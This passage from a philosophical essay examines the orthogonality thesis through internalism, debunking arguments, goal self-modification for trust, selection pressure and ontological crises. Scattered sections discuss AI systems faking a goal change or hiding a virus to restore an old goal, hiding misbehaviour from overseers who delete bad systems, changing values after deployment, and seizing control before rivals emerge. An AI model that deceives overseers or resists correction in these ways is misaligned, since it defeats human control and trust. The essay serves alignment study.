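The third view requires a machine to discover what is right and then act on it. For the second step, its defenders can appeal to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Internalism has some plausibility, because if a man says that eating meat is wrong and then orders a steak without hesitation or regret, his friends will wonder whether he meant it.

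In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% favoured the opposing view, externalism. If answers about internalism and realism were independent, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. The third view therefore depends on a combination of positions that most specialists seem to reject, although the majority could be wrong.

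Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. As Bostrom pointed out, stronger desires could also override the motive that a moral judgement provides.

Dung argues that strong internalism would not help either, because it concerns what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict what effects moral learning will have. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and write excellent papers, but have no inclination to do what she says is right. Strong internalists accept that she could exist, but say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They would have to say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips.

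Yudkowsky identifies a stronger position that contradicts the orthogonality thesis, "universalist moral internalism", which holds that what is right must motivate every being that understands it. Its defenders could say that a paperclip maximiser does not truly understand rightness. But if the machine can predict very accurately what people will say and think about right and wrong, and is no worse at predicting anything else, then whatever understanding it lacks makes no difference to its power.

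Thick definitions of intelligence have the same limitation. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, for instance, counts the ability to tell the valuable from the worthless as part of intelligence. On that definition a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent, but it is no less powerful, like Yudkowsky's builder of Dyson spheres. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without having certain final goals. That would be a discovery about minds, and it would also count against the no-added-difficulty reading.

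Yudkowsky adds that the machine only has to work out which plan makes the most paperclips, and need not hold any view about what is right. It is therefore a mistake to imagine that it has weighed human life against paperclips and reached a different moral verdict from ours. Such a machine would also be no evidence against moral realism, because we could learn nothing about what is right from its behaviour.

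However, people do revise their goals, and a defender of the thesis ought to explain why a superintelligence would be different. Dung suggests comparing a machine's final goal with basic human drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't give up after reflection. The comparison is imperfect, since people have starved themselves for a cause. Häggström thinks people can change their aims so easily partly because they don't know clearly what they want, if they have final goals at all. They try one aim after another until something suits them, which makes them easily swayed by society and culture. If he is right, environments can shape people's goals partly because people are confused about them, and a machine that understood its own goals better would be harder to influence.

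### Moral reasoning as a by-product of goals

Some critics instead look for morality in goal-seeking itself. Any agent with a goal has to rank the steps it could take and decide which risks are justified. A paperclip maximiser might find a plan that would probably multiply its output but could also end production permanently. To choose, it needs some way of comparing the possible gain with the possible loss. These critics conclude that value judgements and justification emerge in every agent that pursues a goal, and they think this weakens the orthogonality thesis.

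The ranking is real, but it is not distinctively moral. A burglar also weighs what is in the safe against the chance of prison. The paperclip maximiser's judgements all depend on its final goal, which it does not have to question, so on this argument the goal can still be anything.

The argument has more force for agents with many goals. People have to balance many concerns, such as hunger and love for their children, and this may keep them from doing anything extreme. A superintelligence with a thousand goals might also be slower to take drastic action than one whose only goal was to make paperclips. That might be a reason to build a machine with many goals, but it doesn't show that a machine with one goal is impossible. The extra goals also might not slow a machine down much, since a computer can easily add up a thousand weighted scores. And if most of the goals gave no weight to human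 life, balancing them would offer people little protection.

### Education as moral improvement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to the thesis because of what it seems to imply about people. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes a passage in which he says that anyone who accepts its "practical version" can't see education and knowledge as ways to improve morally. He also finds it odd that the paperclip maximiser in the usual story masters human moral philosophy to deceive people better but never uses it to question its own instructions. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is obvious.

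As some historical support, Aaronson says that most Nazis with doctorates were second-rate scholars who resented better ones, and that Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions. This is weak evidence of a general connection between ability and goodness, just as Armstrong's list of famous scientists was weak evidence against one. Exceptions like Heisenberg and Jordan are what matter for the possibility reading.

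Education can improve people even if the possibility reading is true. Suppose two students take the same course on how farms treat hens. The first already dislikes cruelty, and when she learns the facts she stops buying eggs from the worst farms. The second doesn't care about hens but owns shares in an egg company. He learns which practices upset customers and advises the company to hide them. Both students gained the same knowledge, but it improved the first because she already disliked cruelty. If 99 in 100 students are like her, it is reasonable to regard such courses as a means of moral improvement, even though the second student shows that a person can learn the facts without becoming kinder.

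Education may also change what people want for its own sake. A student who has never thought about animals might come to care about them after reading a good novel or befriending people who care about them. This would still depend on human psychology. Nearly everyone can feel sympathy, and most people want others to think them fair, so similar experiences are likely to affect them in similar ways. A machine without these dispositions could read the same novel and learn only how people react to it.

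Aaronson's objection does count against other readings. If learning changes people's final goals, the developmental reading is false of people. If intelligent people tend to learn more and therefore have better goals, the statistical reading is false of them too. His phrase "practical version" suggests that he is objecting to these two readings. But someone who holds only the possibility reading can consistently believe that school improves their children's goals.

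It is also uncertain how much education improves people. One commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* had not known that academics thought college made students more ethical, and called the idea a hypothesis worth testing. It would be hard to test fairly, because graduates may have differed from other people before college, and the people they met there may have changed them more than anything they learned.

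### Information that undermines values

On the third view as described so far, better information leads agents towards better goals. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider information that could weaken an agent's confidence in its values without giving it new ones. In their example, you believe that baobabs are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

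According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why this would lead people to moral truths. Some versions cover all moral values, but narrower ones could support the third view. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution casts doubt on egoism but not on impartial concern for everyone's good. An agent that accepted this would be left with a particular goal as a result of learning where its values came from.

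The narrower arguments are hard to limit to their intended targets, though. Dale and Saad imagine an AI system that learns to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice grew out of human tribalism. The system might then reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. The broader arguments leave nothing to replace the values they undermine. Someone who doubts a belief about where baobabs grow can look it up, but it is much less clear what an agent could check if it doubted all of its values.

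An agent's next action depends on how it handles moral uncertainty. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that only people matter, and 20% confident that animals matter equally. A new policy would benefit people by 10 units and harm animals by 30. The policy is worth 10 if only people matter, and −20 if animals matter too. Averaged over both views, it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the agent supports it. A debunking argument then reduces its confidence that only people matter to 55%. The average falls to 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 20 = −3.5, and the agent now opposes the policy. An agent that instead follows whichever view it finds most credible would still support the policy, because it is still 55% confident that only people matter. (Averaging assumes that one can measure both views on the same scale, which Dale and Saad describe as a difficulty for this approach.) The same information can therefore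 reverse one agent's decision but not another's, without giving either agent a new set of values.

These debunking arguments give an agent reason to change its goals only if those goals depend on what it believes to be right. A paperclip maximiser that learned its engineers had chosen its goal as a joke would have no reason to care, because it never thought paperclips were objectively valuable. But a system that tried to do what was right might change considerably. Dale and Saad warn that such a system could behave well throughout training, then encounter debunking arguments after deployment and change its values. They don't think developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments, because the premises are scattered through any large body of text, and removing them would probably damage the system's reasoning about other things. A system that noticed the missing material might also conclude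 that someone was hiding a good reason to change its values. Dale and Saad would prefer systems that change their values too little rather than too much, and that let people correct them.

Dale and Saad take no position on whether the debunking arguments are sound. An AI system might respond to a bad argument as readily as to a good one, so if it changed its values after reading philosophy, that would not show that it had discovered a moral truth.

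### What a good epistemic environment would do

On the third view, if agents with very different final goals all had accurate information, good questions and plenty of time to think, their final goals would become more alike. On the first view, better information would bring their beliefs together, but the paperclip maker and the poet would still want different things. On the second view, each agent's choices would become more stable, but agents with different weights would still disagree about what to choose. On the fourth view, competition might also make agents more alike by favouring whichever goals help their owners to succeed, but on the third view agents should converge even when they gain nothing by agreeing.

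Agreement among people is weak evidence for this prediction, since people share a psychology and much of their culture. The evidence would be stronger if agents built in different ways, with different goals and no incentive to agree, came to want the same things after learning the same facts. Persistent disagreement among well-informed philosophers counts slightly against the view. Its defenders can fairly reply that philosophers are far from ideal reasoners and also disagree about many questions that presumably have right answers.

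Agents could also converge on something terrible for people. Häggström points out that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence that acted on it might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever structure produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom has suggested a compromise that would leave people the Milky Way and give up the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the best outcome ethically. So an epistemic environment that leads agents to the truth would not necessarily be safe.

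Convergence could also be partial. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects, and asks where it could come to rest. Under the orthogonality thesis it could rest almost anywhere, while under the Moral Realism Tall Order there is probably only one resting place. But there might be a few, each attracting goals that start near enough to it. An agent's starting goal would then matter a great deal. The order in which the agent met certain facts and arguments might matter too, if an early one could move its goal close to a different resting place.

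## Fourth view: every pairing is possible, but environments favour some

On the fourth view, environments favour some final goals over others, much as customers who prefer honest traders cause honesty to spread among traders whether or not it is a virtue. Agents could therefore come to share final goals without any of those goals being right. A brilliant paperclip maximiser is still possible, so this view is compatible with the possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis. But among the agents that actually exist, intelligence and goals are related, and many agents are likely to change their goals as they become more capable.

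### Changing a goal to win trust

Miller and colleagues agree that an AI could have a goal as pointless as making paperclips. They argue only against the all-environments reading, which they call the strong thesis. They describe environments in which an intelligent agent would choose to rewrite its own utility function. They think three conditions hold in most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its present utility function if it makes the change, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can observe its utility function at least in part.

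Their simplest example is a promise, shown here with illustrative numbers. Suppose an agent gains 10 if Alice cooperates, and promises her a reward that would use up 3 of that gain. Once Alice has cooperated, the agent has nothing to gain by giving her the reward, so it won't. Alice foresees this and refuses to cooperate, which leaves the agent with 0. But suppose the agent first changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking a promise. It would now rather lose 3 by keeping its promise than lose 5 by breaking it. If Alice can see this, she cooperates, and the agent gets 10 − 3 = 7 by its old goal. Any penalty above 3 would have the same effect.

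| What the agent does | What Alice expects | Result by the agent's old goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old goal | A broken promise | 0 |
| Adds the penalty where Alice can see it | A kept promise | 7 |
| Adds the penalty in secret | A broken promise | 0 |
| Convincingly fakes the penalty | A kept promise | 10 |

Judged by its old goal, the agent gains only from what Alice believes about the penalty, not from the penalty itself. If Alice loses 2 by cooperating and the reward is worth 3 to her, she will cooperate only if she thinks the chance of getting it is more than two in three. An agent that can't convince her of this has no reason to change its goal. The pressure on its final goal therefore comes from its epistemic environment, in particular from what other agents can find out. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could show others its code, or submit to a program that reads the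 code and reports only the utility function. It could also rewrite itself so that its goals are easier to read. It might also reveal them unintentionally through its behaviour.

Alice has good reason to be suspicious, because a convincing fake is worth 10. The agent might really add the penalty but also hide a virus that later restores its old goal. Miller and colleagues expect an agent that has changed its goal to search itself for such traps, since under its new goal it does not want to change back. All this checking takes resources, which makes the change less valuable.

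Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can often rely on reputation instead. But an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can cheat today and visibly reform tomorrow, so others will give its good record less weight. Declining to reform may also look bad. Miller and colleagues compare it to a first date where you could cast a spell that everyone knows would force you to tell the truth. If you didn't cast it, your date would wonder why.

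The promise game is less damaging to the thesis than it may look, because changing a final goal is a drastic way to become trustworthy. The agent could instead leave the reward with a third party who pays Alice once she has cooperated. It would still get 7 and would keep its original final goal. Under some theories of rational choice, the agent should also keep its promise if Alice is good at predicting what it will do, so an agent that followed one of them would not need the penalty. (Miller and colleagues mention the debate about these theories and set it aside.) An agent therefore has reason to change its final goal, and so override goal-content integrity, only when it can't commit itself in a less drastic way. Bostrom already allowed for this exception. Miller and colleagues add that it depends on intelligence, because an agent has to understand the game before it can see what a change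 would gain.

### What other agents reward

Social pressure of this kind does not always make an agent nicer. Suppose two agents have to split $100, and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent is the same, and then both get nothing. An agent might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. But it would have trouble defining blackmail, since a barista who withholds a coffee until you pay is also making a demand.

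Even honesty can put an agent at a disadvantage. In another of their games, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows that the castle is strong will leave, one who knows that it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will only raid the fields. If the attacker knows that the agent can't lie, the agent will announce a strong castle but can't hide a weak one by staying silent, so it loses the castle half the time. If the attacker knows that the agent can lie, it ignores the announcements and always raids the fields. If the agent loses 2 in a raid and 10 when the castle is destroyed, the honest agent loses 5 on average and the known liar only 2. If a raid meant a loss of 6, honesty would be the better policy. So an agent might have reason to adopt honesty as a final goal in some environments and to avoid it in others.

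A series of such changes can leave an agent with a goal it would never have agreed to adopt at the start. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each changing its goal to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because under their new goal the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would accept later changes only if they also served its original goal. The thumbtack maximiser would want assurances too, because its ally's new concern for thumbtacks is worth little if the next change could erase it.

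### From one agent to a crowd

How much an agent would change its goal depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues describe three classes of environment. An agent that is far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to care how others treat it, so it has no reason to change its goal. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes, and its intelligence will affect which ones. In a hyper-competitive environment, an agent has to give up nearly all of its original goal to survive.

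An environment is hyper-competitive, in their sense, if many agents compete for scarce resources, being slightly less competitive than one's peers is fatal, every agent has the same technology, and the agents do not coordinate to limit the competition. Suppose each agent devotes a share p of its utility function to whatever gives it influence over other agents, such as loyalty to allies, and the rest to its original goal. If most agents have a p of 50%, an agent with 51% will be a more attractive ally and get more resources. The others must match it or die, and this repeats until p is close to 100%. Similarly, economists expect perfect competition to reduce firms' profits to zero. The agents would all be better off if they agreed on a maximum p, but each could cheat by making a change that only one neighbour can see.

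Even then, they might not all end up with the same goal. Suppose agents are either aggressive or passive. Two passive agents get 2 each when they meet, and two aggressive ones lose 2 each by fighting. When an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 4 and the passive one gets nothing. Whichever type is rarer does better, and the two do equally well when each makes up half of the population, so competition would maintain a mixture.

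Miller and colleagues present their cases as counterexamples to the all-environments reading, but only the hyper-competitive one clearly rules out a wide range of pairs. A brilliant agent with a few powerful neighbours could still want only paperclips if it couldn't rewrite itself, or if nobody could read its goal. Such agents might be rare in that environment but would still be possible. The cases are stronger objections to the developmental reading, since an agent that learns more game theory may change its final goal as a result.

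They are also less reassuring than they seem. An AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to compromise, and this is the situation that many people fear. (It might still behave well if it expected to meet equals from elsewhere in the universe, who could judge its character by how it had treated life on Earth.)

### Limited computing power

The agents described so far change their goals on purpose. Goals might also change because thinking uses limited resources. To apply the expected utility formula, which supports the first view, an agent must score every action by every outcome that might follow, and no physical agent can do this in a complicated world. An argument for orthogonality that starts from the formula therefore assumes unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how well the argument applies to agents with limited computing power. This objection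 from bounded rationality is central to Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, uses her thesis to support a stronger claim.

According to the obliqueness thesis, an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents' values need not converge. Part of the argument is that simple agents act on habits and urges that often conflict, so no single utility function describes these agents well. If more intelligent agents remove these conflicts to avoid being exploited, then intelligence correlates with the *form* of an agent's goals.

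Becoming consistent may also change the content of goals. Someone who turns down nearly every small bet in her favour may work out what this implies about larger bets, decide that no sensible attitude to money could justify refusing them, and start accepting the small ones. She may have changed what she wants or found out what she wanted all along. On the obliqueness thesis, there may be no good answer as to which happened, because agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay fixed.

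A mathematical model called logical induction gives some idea of what such an agent might be like. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which computer programs bet on them and a theorem prover settles the bets. Given enough time, provable statements get probabilities close to 1. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and their probabilities can settle at very different levels. These statements are a bit like values, because two reasoners could disagree about them for ever without either making a mistake. But their probabilities change as the market makes them consistent with everything else, and it is hard to know in advance which statements can be neither proved nor disproved. If an agent's values behaved like these probabilities, they would change with reflection and still differ from other agents' values in the end.

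This is only an analogy, and a designer might be able to store a goal where the agent's reasoning can't alter it. It is also unclear how to measure how oblique real agents are. If the thesis is right, it counts against the developmental and statistical readings, but it slightly supports the possibility reading, since it predicts that intelligent agents will continue to differ in their values.

Limited computing power also revives the objection that a paperclip maximiser would lose to rivals who are curious by nature, because it has to judge which research will be useful. Suppose these judgements take 5% of its computing power, while a rival that enjoys research for its own sake doesn't make them. The paperclip maximiser would then run at 95% efficiency, which is about the standard Yudkowsky proposed for the no-added-difficulty reading. The true loss may be smaller, because the curious rival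 will waste effort on subjects that never prove useful, and because the paperclip maximiser could adopt a rule of exploring whatever is new and review the rule once a year. Between reviews, however, the rule would work much like a final goal, and if it were never reviewed, it would be hard to distinguish from one.

### Values as filters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen makes a stronger version of this objection. He argues that an agent needs values to be intelligent at all. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would have to consider about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences to be sure of finding the best one, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. An agent that first built a neutral picture of its surroundings and then evaluated every possible plan would never act. This is Heylighen's version of the frame problem, a classic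 AI puzzle about how an agent can ignore what is irrelevant. Organisms solve it with values, which direct their attention to whatever has mattered for survival. An animal that tastes a bitter berry spits it out without calculating the risk of poison.

Heylighen concludes that an agent with a single overriding goal could not cope with the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of hazards, such as rust, termites, earthquakes and nesting birds, and how its remedies might interfere with each other. For instance, metal beams keep out termites, but they rust. If he is right, even the possibility reading is doubtful for goals like making paperclips.

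But chess programs seem to be a counterexample. They play far better than people, and their only goal is to win. They estimate how promising a position is and concentrate on the better moves. These estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, but they serve the goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn to notice rust and ignore most birds because this had led to more paperclips in the past. The frame problem is a good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs many local values, but these need not be kind or serve as final goals.

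Heylighen's argument is stronger for creatures that evolved. Many people still dislike bitter medicine after they learn that it will cure them, so the filter's effect on them does not depend on their other goals. An environment that gives its inhabitants filters like this will affect what they want as well as what they notice, so it can be the kind of common cause that counts against the statistical reading.

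### Land and the argument from selection

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that intelligence changes goals in a particular direction. According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, he thinks competition leads agents to want self-preservation, resources and better abilities as ends in themselves, not just as means. Above all, they come to want more intelligence. Land expects intelligent agents to converge on similar values, whereas Taylor thinks they may end up with many different ones. But Land does not expect them to converge on morality, as the third view does, and nothing in his account suggests that they would treat people well.

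One argument for Land's view is that a system becomes very intelligent only if something keeps driving it to think. A goal that could switch off this drive would limit the system's intelligence. The usual answer, as with curiosity, is that a system that wants paperclips has this drive as long as being more intelligent gets it more paperclips. So Land's view needs a reason why wanting intelligence for its own sake is better than wanting it as a means.

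The essay's explanation for this is selection. It accepts that weird minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality, but it denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition are likely to produce an arbitrary, simple goal. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes, resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and fight off rivals that pursue power directly. Rivals that want intelligence and open options for their own sake don't have these burdens, so they should win in the long run.

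Even a small penalty could matter if it compounds over generations, although a 5% penalty made almost no difference in Christiano's toy contest between two projects. Suppose two populations of equal size copy themselves, and one doubles in each generation while the other, with a 5% penalty, grows by a factor of 1.9. The penalised population makes up about 37% of the total after 10 generations, about 7% after 50, and about 0.6% after 100. A penalty small enough to meet Yudkowsky's standard for the no-added-difficulty reading could therefore still make paperclip maximisers very rare.

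The penalty may not fall on simple goals, though. Thinking uses energy, so competition can also favour agents that think no more than they need to. A commenter on the essay points to ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so well, and suggests that swarms of unsophisticated agents that copy themselves quickly might beat very intelligent ones. One reply is that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. That is a good reason to think intelligence is useful, but a paperclip maximiser would be intelligent too. It is also unclear why "intelligence" should be easier to carry from one theory of physics to the next than "paperclip".

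Selection also needs competitors. An agent with a foolish goal might win early and then suppress every rival, which the essay calls the strongest objection to its argument. The essay answers that the agent would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats, all of which take intelligence. This seems true, but the agent could do all of it in order to make paperclips. Without rivals, a 5% penalty would only reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

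### Selection among agents and change within one

Selection can change how common a goal is in a population without changing any agent's goals. In the example of the two populations, no agent stops wanting paperclips, but the agents that want them become a smaller share of the total. If the agents whose share grows are also more intelligent, the result refutes the statistical reading. It has no bearing on the developmental reading, which concerns whether an individual agent keeps its goals as it learns. In the promise game, by contrast, a single agent changes its goal, and no competitor has to die out.

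The essay's main claim is about selection, that some goals have a "systematic Darwinian advantage", but its evidence from human history mostly concerns how people's goals develop. People began with a desire for status and an urge to explore, and they now study category theory, build rockets and go on expeditions to Antarctica. The essay takes this to show that goals become broader as intelligence grows. That may be true, but people who build rockets still want food, sex and status, and some may be building rockets to gain status. The history is also poor evidence about selection, because rocket engineers did not become common by having more children than other people.

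The traits that selection favours depend on who is selecting and what they can see. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that people could create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness by deleting every AI that tried to misbehave. This assumes that the systems are not deceptive. Any that could hide their misbehaviour would survive alongside the friendly ones, just as a convincing fake would be enough to win Alice's cooperation.

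A comment on *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* proposes that in a world consisting entirely of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, agents would converge on cooperation as a value. Cooperative behaviour might well spread there, but a paperclip maximiser would also cooperate if this led to more paperclips. Selection would separate it from an agent that valued cooperation for its own sake only if one of them was worse at cooperating or others could tell them apart. The commenter then says the question becomes how probable a set of values is, given the environment and the way an agent develops. The fourth view would need to answer that question.

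### The reply that nobody claimed otherwise

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often reply that nobody has made the claim these arguments are meant to refute. Even Yudkowsky's strong form, they say, is only about how hard it would be for someone with a deep understanding of intelligence to design a mind from scratch. It does not imply that competition or training would produce all goals equally often, which would be obviously false. Defenders also think it is hard for an agent to keep its goal through drastic changes, which is one of their main reasons for expecting advanced AI to be hard to control.

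As a point about definitions, this is mostly right. Neither the obliqueness thesis nor the selection argument refutes the possibility reading, which the essay explicitly accepts. To refute the no-added-difficulty reading, they would have to show that the disadvantage of a simple goal comes from having the goal itself and that no better design could avoid it. They make such a disadvantage plausible for agents produced by evolution or training, but a single design that avoided it would be enough for the reading to survive.

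Some defenders do rely on a stronger claim, as Cooper complained. They say that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence that keeps pursuing a worthless goal. This is a prediction about agents that people might build, so an argument about how goals persist is relevant to it. But the selection argument would have to show that the risk is small, and a long-run advantage for other goals does not show this if one agent could take control before that advantage takes effect.

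Even if the selection argument succeeded, it would not show that advanced AI is safe. An agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake could turn the matter that people need into computers as readily as another agent would turn it into paperclips. The essay accepts this and says that a real superintelligence might not care whether people survive. It also says that evidence against its prediction would include narrow-minded agents regularly beating intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments, or increasingly capable AI systems keeping exactly the goals they had acquired in training while their concepts changed.

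## Whether a final goal survives a change of concepts

A paperclip maximiser needs a concept of a paperclip, and that concept may change or disappear as the agent learns. On the first view, the agent restates its goal in its new concepts and still wants the same thing. On the other views, attention, reason or competition can alter the goal in the process.

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may refer to things that the new model does not contain. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where "ontology" means the agent's model. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include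 them at all. It can't plan until it works out which states of the new model count as the right temperature.

An agent that cares only about its own sensory input, like AIXI, avoids the problem, because the list of possible inputs stays the same whatever it believes about their causes. If this were the only reliable solution, Christiano might be right that only such goals stay stable in powerful agents. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory, because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

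### Translating a utility function

His own method is to translate the utility function from the old model to the new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The old utility function, U₀, gives a value to each state of the old model. The agent needs a map φ, which takes each state s of the new model and gives the probability that it corresponds to each state o of the old one. The value of s is then an average:

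U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) × U₀(o)

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to doing so.

To measure how close φ comes to this, de Blanc adds a second map from the old model back to the new one. His test translates a state in the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates that prediction back. The translated prediction should match the new model's direct prediction. He applies the same test in the other direction, and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict. He adds up the disagreements, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a program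 adjusts both maps until no small change reduces the total.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares, with a probability of about one half for each. The right end is therefore still worth 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

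The goal survives so well because the agent can see the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent would partly want to stand on a square it had not known existed.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The program also found several local optima, maps that no small change would improve even though a better map might exist elsewhere. The goal of an agent that stopped searching too soon could therefore depend on where its search started. Some people who have since worked on the problem doubt that it has a satisfactory solution, and this doubt is one of the arguments for the obliqueness thesis.

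### Steel, plastic and wire

A smaller example shows what can go wrong when the old model is crude. Suppose an agent's old model has only two kinds of object: clips, worth 1, and everything else, worth 0. Every clip the agent has seen was steel. Its new model distinguishes steel clips, plastic clips and pieces of bent wire. The agent could translate its goal by shape or by material, with the following illustrative results.

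| | By shape | By material | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel clip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plastic clip | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Bent wire | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The two translations agree about steel clips but rank plastic clips and bent wire in opposite orders. Both fit every judgment the agent has made so far, so the old goal doesn't determine which is right.

How the agent translates its goal can change what it makes. Suppose it can make 100 steel clips, 150 plastic clips or 150 pieces of bent wire. The plastic clips are best by shape, with a total of 150, and the wire is best by material, with 135. An agent that gives each translation half the weight will make steel clips, which aren't the best option under either translation alone, because they score 100 and the other two options score 82.5 each.

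De Blanc's criterion favours maps that preserve sensor readings, so an agent's sensors would determine how its goal was translated and what it went on to want. If the agent recognises clips with a camera, a plastic clip gives the same reading as an old clip, which favours translation by shape. If it uses a magnet, bent wire gives the same reading as an old clip, but plastic doesn't.

Goal-content integrity doesn't help, because an agent can't set out to protect its goal until it knows which of the candidates is its goal. In a footnote citing de Blanc, Bostrom says that an agent with a new ontology might change how it represents its goal in order to carry the goal over. This treats the crisis as a change of notation, which is fair if one translation is clearly best, but there may be no best translation for plastic and wire.

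In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) objects to the claim that a rational agent would never change its final goal. He argues that this assumes a complete separation between an agent's beliefs about the world and its goals. Today's machines seem to confirm the separation, since one could program the same self-driving car to carry passengers safely or to knock over all the stop signs in an area. But an agent understands its goal in terms of its picture of the world, so an agent that learns will probably come to understand its goal differently. Totschnig quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that a better understanding of reality might reveal old goals to be "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

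Totschnig considers this objection decisive. It does show that an agent can't keep its goal completely independent of its beliefs, but people can learn a lot about something and still want it. They still wanted to be warm after physicists stopped thinking of heat as a fluid. A missionary who wants to save souls and then stops believing in them is in a worse position. He might devote himself to people's happiness or characters instead, or give up.

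### Concepts that carry over

A theorem about translation helps explain why a goal about warmth survives a change of concepts better than a goal about souls. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Their theorem gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. If Alice is an agent before it changes its model, and Bob is the same agent afterwards, a goal about Alice's variable will survive whenever she has this guarantee.

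Take two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's and Bob's variables must each explain everything that the observations have in common, so that anyone who knows the variable Λ learns nothing more about one observation from the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. They prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when her variable also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that either observation alone determines it. The two observations then share all the information about Alice's variable, and since Bob's variable accounts for whatever they share, it must determine hers. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's would have to be a function of each. Similar results hold if the conditions are only approximately true.

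Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can work out the temperature from either of two separate parts of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other. De Blanc's agent may therefore have less difficulty keeping its goal than it seems, provided that its quantum model makes nearly the same predictions about the gas as its classical one.

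"Clip" also met both conditions while the agent's world contained only steel clips and paper. The agent could recognise a clip by its outline or with a magnet, and the two tests always gave the same result. In a world with plastic clips and bent wire, the results sometimes differ, and the guarantee no longer holds. So whether a concept carries over depends partly on what the environment contains.

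Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such variables do not always exist, but they think concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, so they must already have singled out most of the likely meanings, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This supports the first view, because goals about ordinary things like warmth probably survive most changes of theory. It is not evidence that values converge, since two agents could have the same concept of a clip while one wants as many clips as possible and the other as few as possible.

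### Whether discovery requires flexible goals

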